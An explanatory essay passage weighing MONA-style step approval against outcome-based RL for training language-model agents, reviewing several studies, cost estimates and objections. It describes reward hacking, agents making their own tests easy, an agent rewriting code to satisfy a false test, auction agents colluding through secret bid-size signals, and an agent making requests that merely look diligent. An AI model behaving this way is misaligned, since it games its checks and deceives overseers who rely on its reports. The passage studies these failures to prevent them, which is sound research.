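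Two recent methods for training agents did better with higher discount factors. In *ProCredit* (2026), raising the factor from 0.95 to 1 improved task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. In *Back to the Definition* (2026), raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 improved the score from 95.6 to 96.9 on household tasks in ALFWorld and from 76.3 to 81.0 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

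These results are weak evidence that setting the discount factor to zero, as MONA does, would be disastrous, especially for large models. When *ProCredit* discounted rewards, a successful attempt earned less credit the longer it took, so the models learned to use fewer turns whether or not the task needed them. MONA has no such penalty on length, because a rater can give the first step of a long plan full marks. Neither experiment replaced the credit lost to discounting with a rater's forecast.

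The same caution applies to *UI-S1* (2025), which trained agents to operate graphical interfaces. It found that training on recorded demonstrations was stable but did poorly on tasks with many steps, because it had no signal about the whole attempt. The researchers fixed this by adding discounted future rewards. Approval can also supply information about the rest of the task, but they did not test it.

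A process reward can also be too faithful to the outcome. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) works out when an agent that maximises the sum of its step rewards will also maximise the final outcome. This requires every action that is best by the step rewards to be best for the outcome too. If the step rewards reverse the order of two actions, or give a bad action the same top score as a good one, the agent may do worse. One safe construction, potential-based shaping, gives each step the change in some measure $\Phi$ of how promising the situation is:

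$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the step. When an agent adds these rewards up over a whole task, the intermediate values cancel, so the best plan stays the same. This is useful if the outcome measure is right. But if the plan with the highest outcome reward is a hack, shaping preserves the hack as well.

### Where one step at a time was enough

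The best recent evidence for myopic training comes from programming. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair their own code over several turns, but rewarded each new program only for the share of hidden tests it passed. They first had a model make up to three attempts at each problem and saved the records. In training, the new model was given part of a record, wrote the next program and received its reward immediately, with no later rewards added.

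On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this method raised the share solved by two 8-billion-parameter models, one by 9.0 percentage points to 31.7% and the other by 6.2 points to 38.5%. It did at least as well as two methods that trained on whole multi-turn attempts. The models also kept improving over up to eight turns, although they had trained on no more than three. Training also took less compute, since the model wrote only one program at a time instead of playing out the whole attempt.

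This works because a bad program does little lasting damage. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, had already pointed out that a model can, in principle, write the correct program next whatever it wrote before. In that case, the value lost by choosing program $a$ instead of the best one is

$$A^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \max_{a'} R(s,a')$$

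where $R$ is the share of tests passed. A program that passes 30% of the tests when the best would pass all of them loses 0.7, however many turns remain. The loss can never exceed 1. Deleting the shop's customer records is different, because the cost continues through every later step.

Chen and colleagues also chose data that suited their assumption, keeping only records in which the first model had solved the problem at some point. Their theory puts an upper bound on how much one-step training can lose, but the bound grows with the number of turns and with how far the new model moves away from the model that produced the records.

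COBALT is myopic in the same sense as MONA, but it has no rater. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a myopic agent sometimes needs no approval. The experiment therefore shows that later rewards can be removed without hurting performance when the immediate reward is informative. It doesn't test whether a rater's forecast can make up for an uninformative immediate reward, as MONA needs in long tasks.

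### What outcome training teaches an agent

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied what agents gain from training on whole attempts. They took a language model and a version of it trained on outcomes, put both in the same situations, drew 16 actions from each and compared the actions' average quality. In FrozenLake, where an agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes, they could calculate the exact value of every move. In a multi-turn programming task, they measured quality by the share of tests passed.

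The trained model chose better actions in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in programming. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action first, it did better in 65.7% and 67.3% of cases. It also finished the task more often after an error (51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake, and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming). During training on the programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

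An agent trained this way performs best when it has enough turns to correct itself. With few turns, its advantage over the original model shrank or reversed on some tasks. Zhu and colleagues see a risk when actions are irreversible, such as financial transactions or changes to a database. Step approval should be more useful there, because it rewards the quality of each action directly.

Approval can also teach an agent to recover from mistakes if raters see enough situations that follow one. Shah's restaurant example assumes that they do. Raters can often recognise a good correction, so there is no obvious reason for approval to fail here. However, an agent trained only on records of successful work would have few chances to learn recovery.

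Accurate step scores also helped in FrozenLake, where rewarding each move by its exact value made performance much steadier across different limits on turns. On a test of calling software tools, where calculating exact values was impossible, two methods that estimated the credit for each step did about as well as ordinary outcome training. Zhu and colleagues conclude that accurate step scores are impractical for most real applications. They did not test scores from human raters with AI help, which would settle the question for MONA.

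### Can approval compete?

Byrnes thinks advanced AI would lose a great deal of capability, possibly so much that the agent couldn't do anything significant. His main argument is that raters lack context. Suppose an agent designing an airplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the rater would have to understand much of the design so far to know that. The agent chooses proposals only by how good they look, so the rater must be able to pick the useful question out of perhaps a thousand similar ones.

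If only one of 1,000 proposed questions is useful, a rater who rejects 99% of the useless ones would still accept about ten of them. If the agent learned to choose among the accepted questions at random, it would ask the useful one about one time in eleven. Byrnes expects a rater could do better only by repeating much of the project.

Under the cost formula, if a rater needed $100 worth of time to catch up before each judgment, instead of $3, judging 200 single actions would cost $20,200. Raters who stayed with a project throughout would need most of that catch-up time only once. An AI helper could also follow the whole project and show the rater which design decision depends on the temper of the bolts. The objection is therefore strongest against an occasional outside auditor and weaker against the permanent overseer with many helpers that Shah imagines.

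Byrnes has another objection that helpers would find harder to answer. An agent that works on laser sensors for cars might ask to buy a safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about a legal limit. The purchase is worthwhile only if the agent doesn't know the limit, and the rater can't tell whether it does. The agent might already know the answer and make the request because it looks diligent. A helper could ask a copy of the agent the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The rater would probably end up rewarding research that would help the rater, and the agent would be worse at filling gaps in its own knowledge.

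Byrnes assumed that future AI would learn mainly by a kind of RL that resembles learning in the brain, and he said his conclusions might not apply to language models. For the systems of 2023, he thought assisted approval might have no disadvantage compared with rewarding outcomes, or even an advantage. He also worried that his objections had good answers he had not tried hard enough to find.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary RL, which optimises that reward directly. They argue that the resulting agent need not be less useful, since the MONA agent in their coding experiment wrote better programs than the ordinary RL agent. Lindner told Filan that, for the same reason, MONA might plausibly improve real performance in the near term.

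When MONA came out in early 2025, Shah saw little reason to use it because he saw little serious reward hacking in systems at the time. The hacking rates that Gui and Thaman reported for coding models in 2026 weaken that reason, although MONA would not prevent shortcuts that fit into one step. A commenter on the blog post asked why companies had not already adopted the method if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about their reasons, but he doubted that any lab was so efficient that nobody could suggest an improvement. The lack of adoption is some evidence that approval is expensive or weak, but companies might also have held back because they preferred a measure they could already optimise.

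We would learn more from a realistic experiment than from either side's arguments. Lindner said his team had hoped to run one and had started with more complex coding and multi-agent tasks, but found it too difficult at the time to train language models over many turns. An appendix to the paper by Farquhar and colleagues describes one attempt, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to keep them competing. The agents trained with ordinary RL tried collusion, including secret signals in the size of their first bids, but they always returned to honest bidding. Because there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent, the researchers could not tell whether it helped.

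Lindner expected such experiments to be much easier by 2025, because language models had become better agents. Heath's seems to be the only later public test of MONA, and it used only the gridworld. A fair comparison would give both methods the same total budget for labels and computing, then evaluate the agents with a check that neither method used in training.

### When can developers trust the outcome?

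Ordinary RL is the better choice when a check is cheap, fast and hard to game. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written for a computer to check. If the proof passes, it is correct even if nobody understands the steps the agent took to find it. People need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do so before training. Collecting 200 human judgments of the steps would add cost and might discourage an unusual proof.

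Games such as Go come close to this standard. Farquhar and colleagues consider victory in the video game StarCraft slightly less well defined, because people also expect a limit on how many actions a player takes per minute. Nobody can write down everything that counts as success in a conversation or in general work on a computer.

Software tests fall in between. They take few resources to run, but someone has to write them, and they may be incomplete or wrong. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model wrote a correct program and then received a false test result. It changed the program to satisfy the false test and failed most of the real ones. The researchers found that even the latest models were prone to this, and that including false results in the training records made their own models more resistant. An agent that writes its own tests can also make them easy, as in the DeepMind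 experiment.

Other outcomes arrive too late to be much use. For a plan like the city's transit system, an advance judgment may be the only practical training signal. Profit arrives sooner, but an agent can earn it by fraud. Checking the shop's monthly sales also would not reveal that customers' addresses had leaked.

Whether approval is worth the extra money therefore depends on the task. In the invented budget, the approval model costs $74,000 more than outcome checks over 10,000 attempts. If ordinary RL had a 5% chance of teaching the shop's agent a hack that did $2 million of damage, and approval prevented it, the expected saving would be $100,000. Approval would then be worthwhile as long as any loss in the agent's performance cost the shop less than the remaining $26,000.

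Farquhar and colleagues expect approval to become the better choice for more tasks as agents take on work with vague goals and gain more influence over the measures used to rate them. Even before then, they suggest MONA for safety properties where developers can't accept even rare hidden failures and don't trust a monitor to catch them all. They compare ordinary RL against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and lets the resistant ones multiply.
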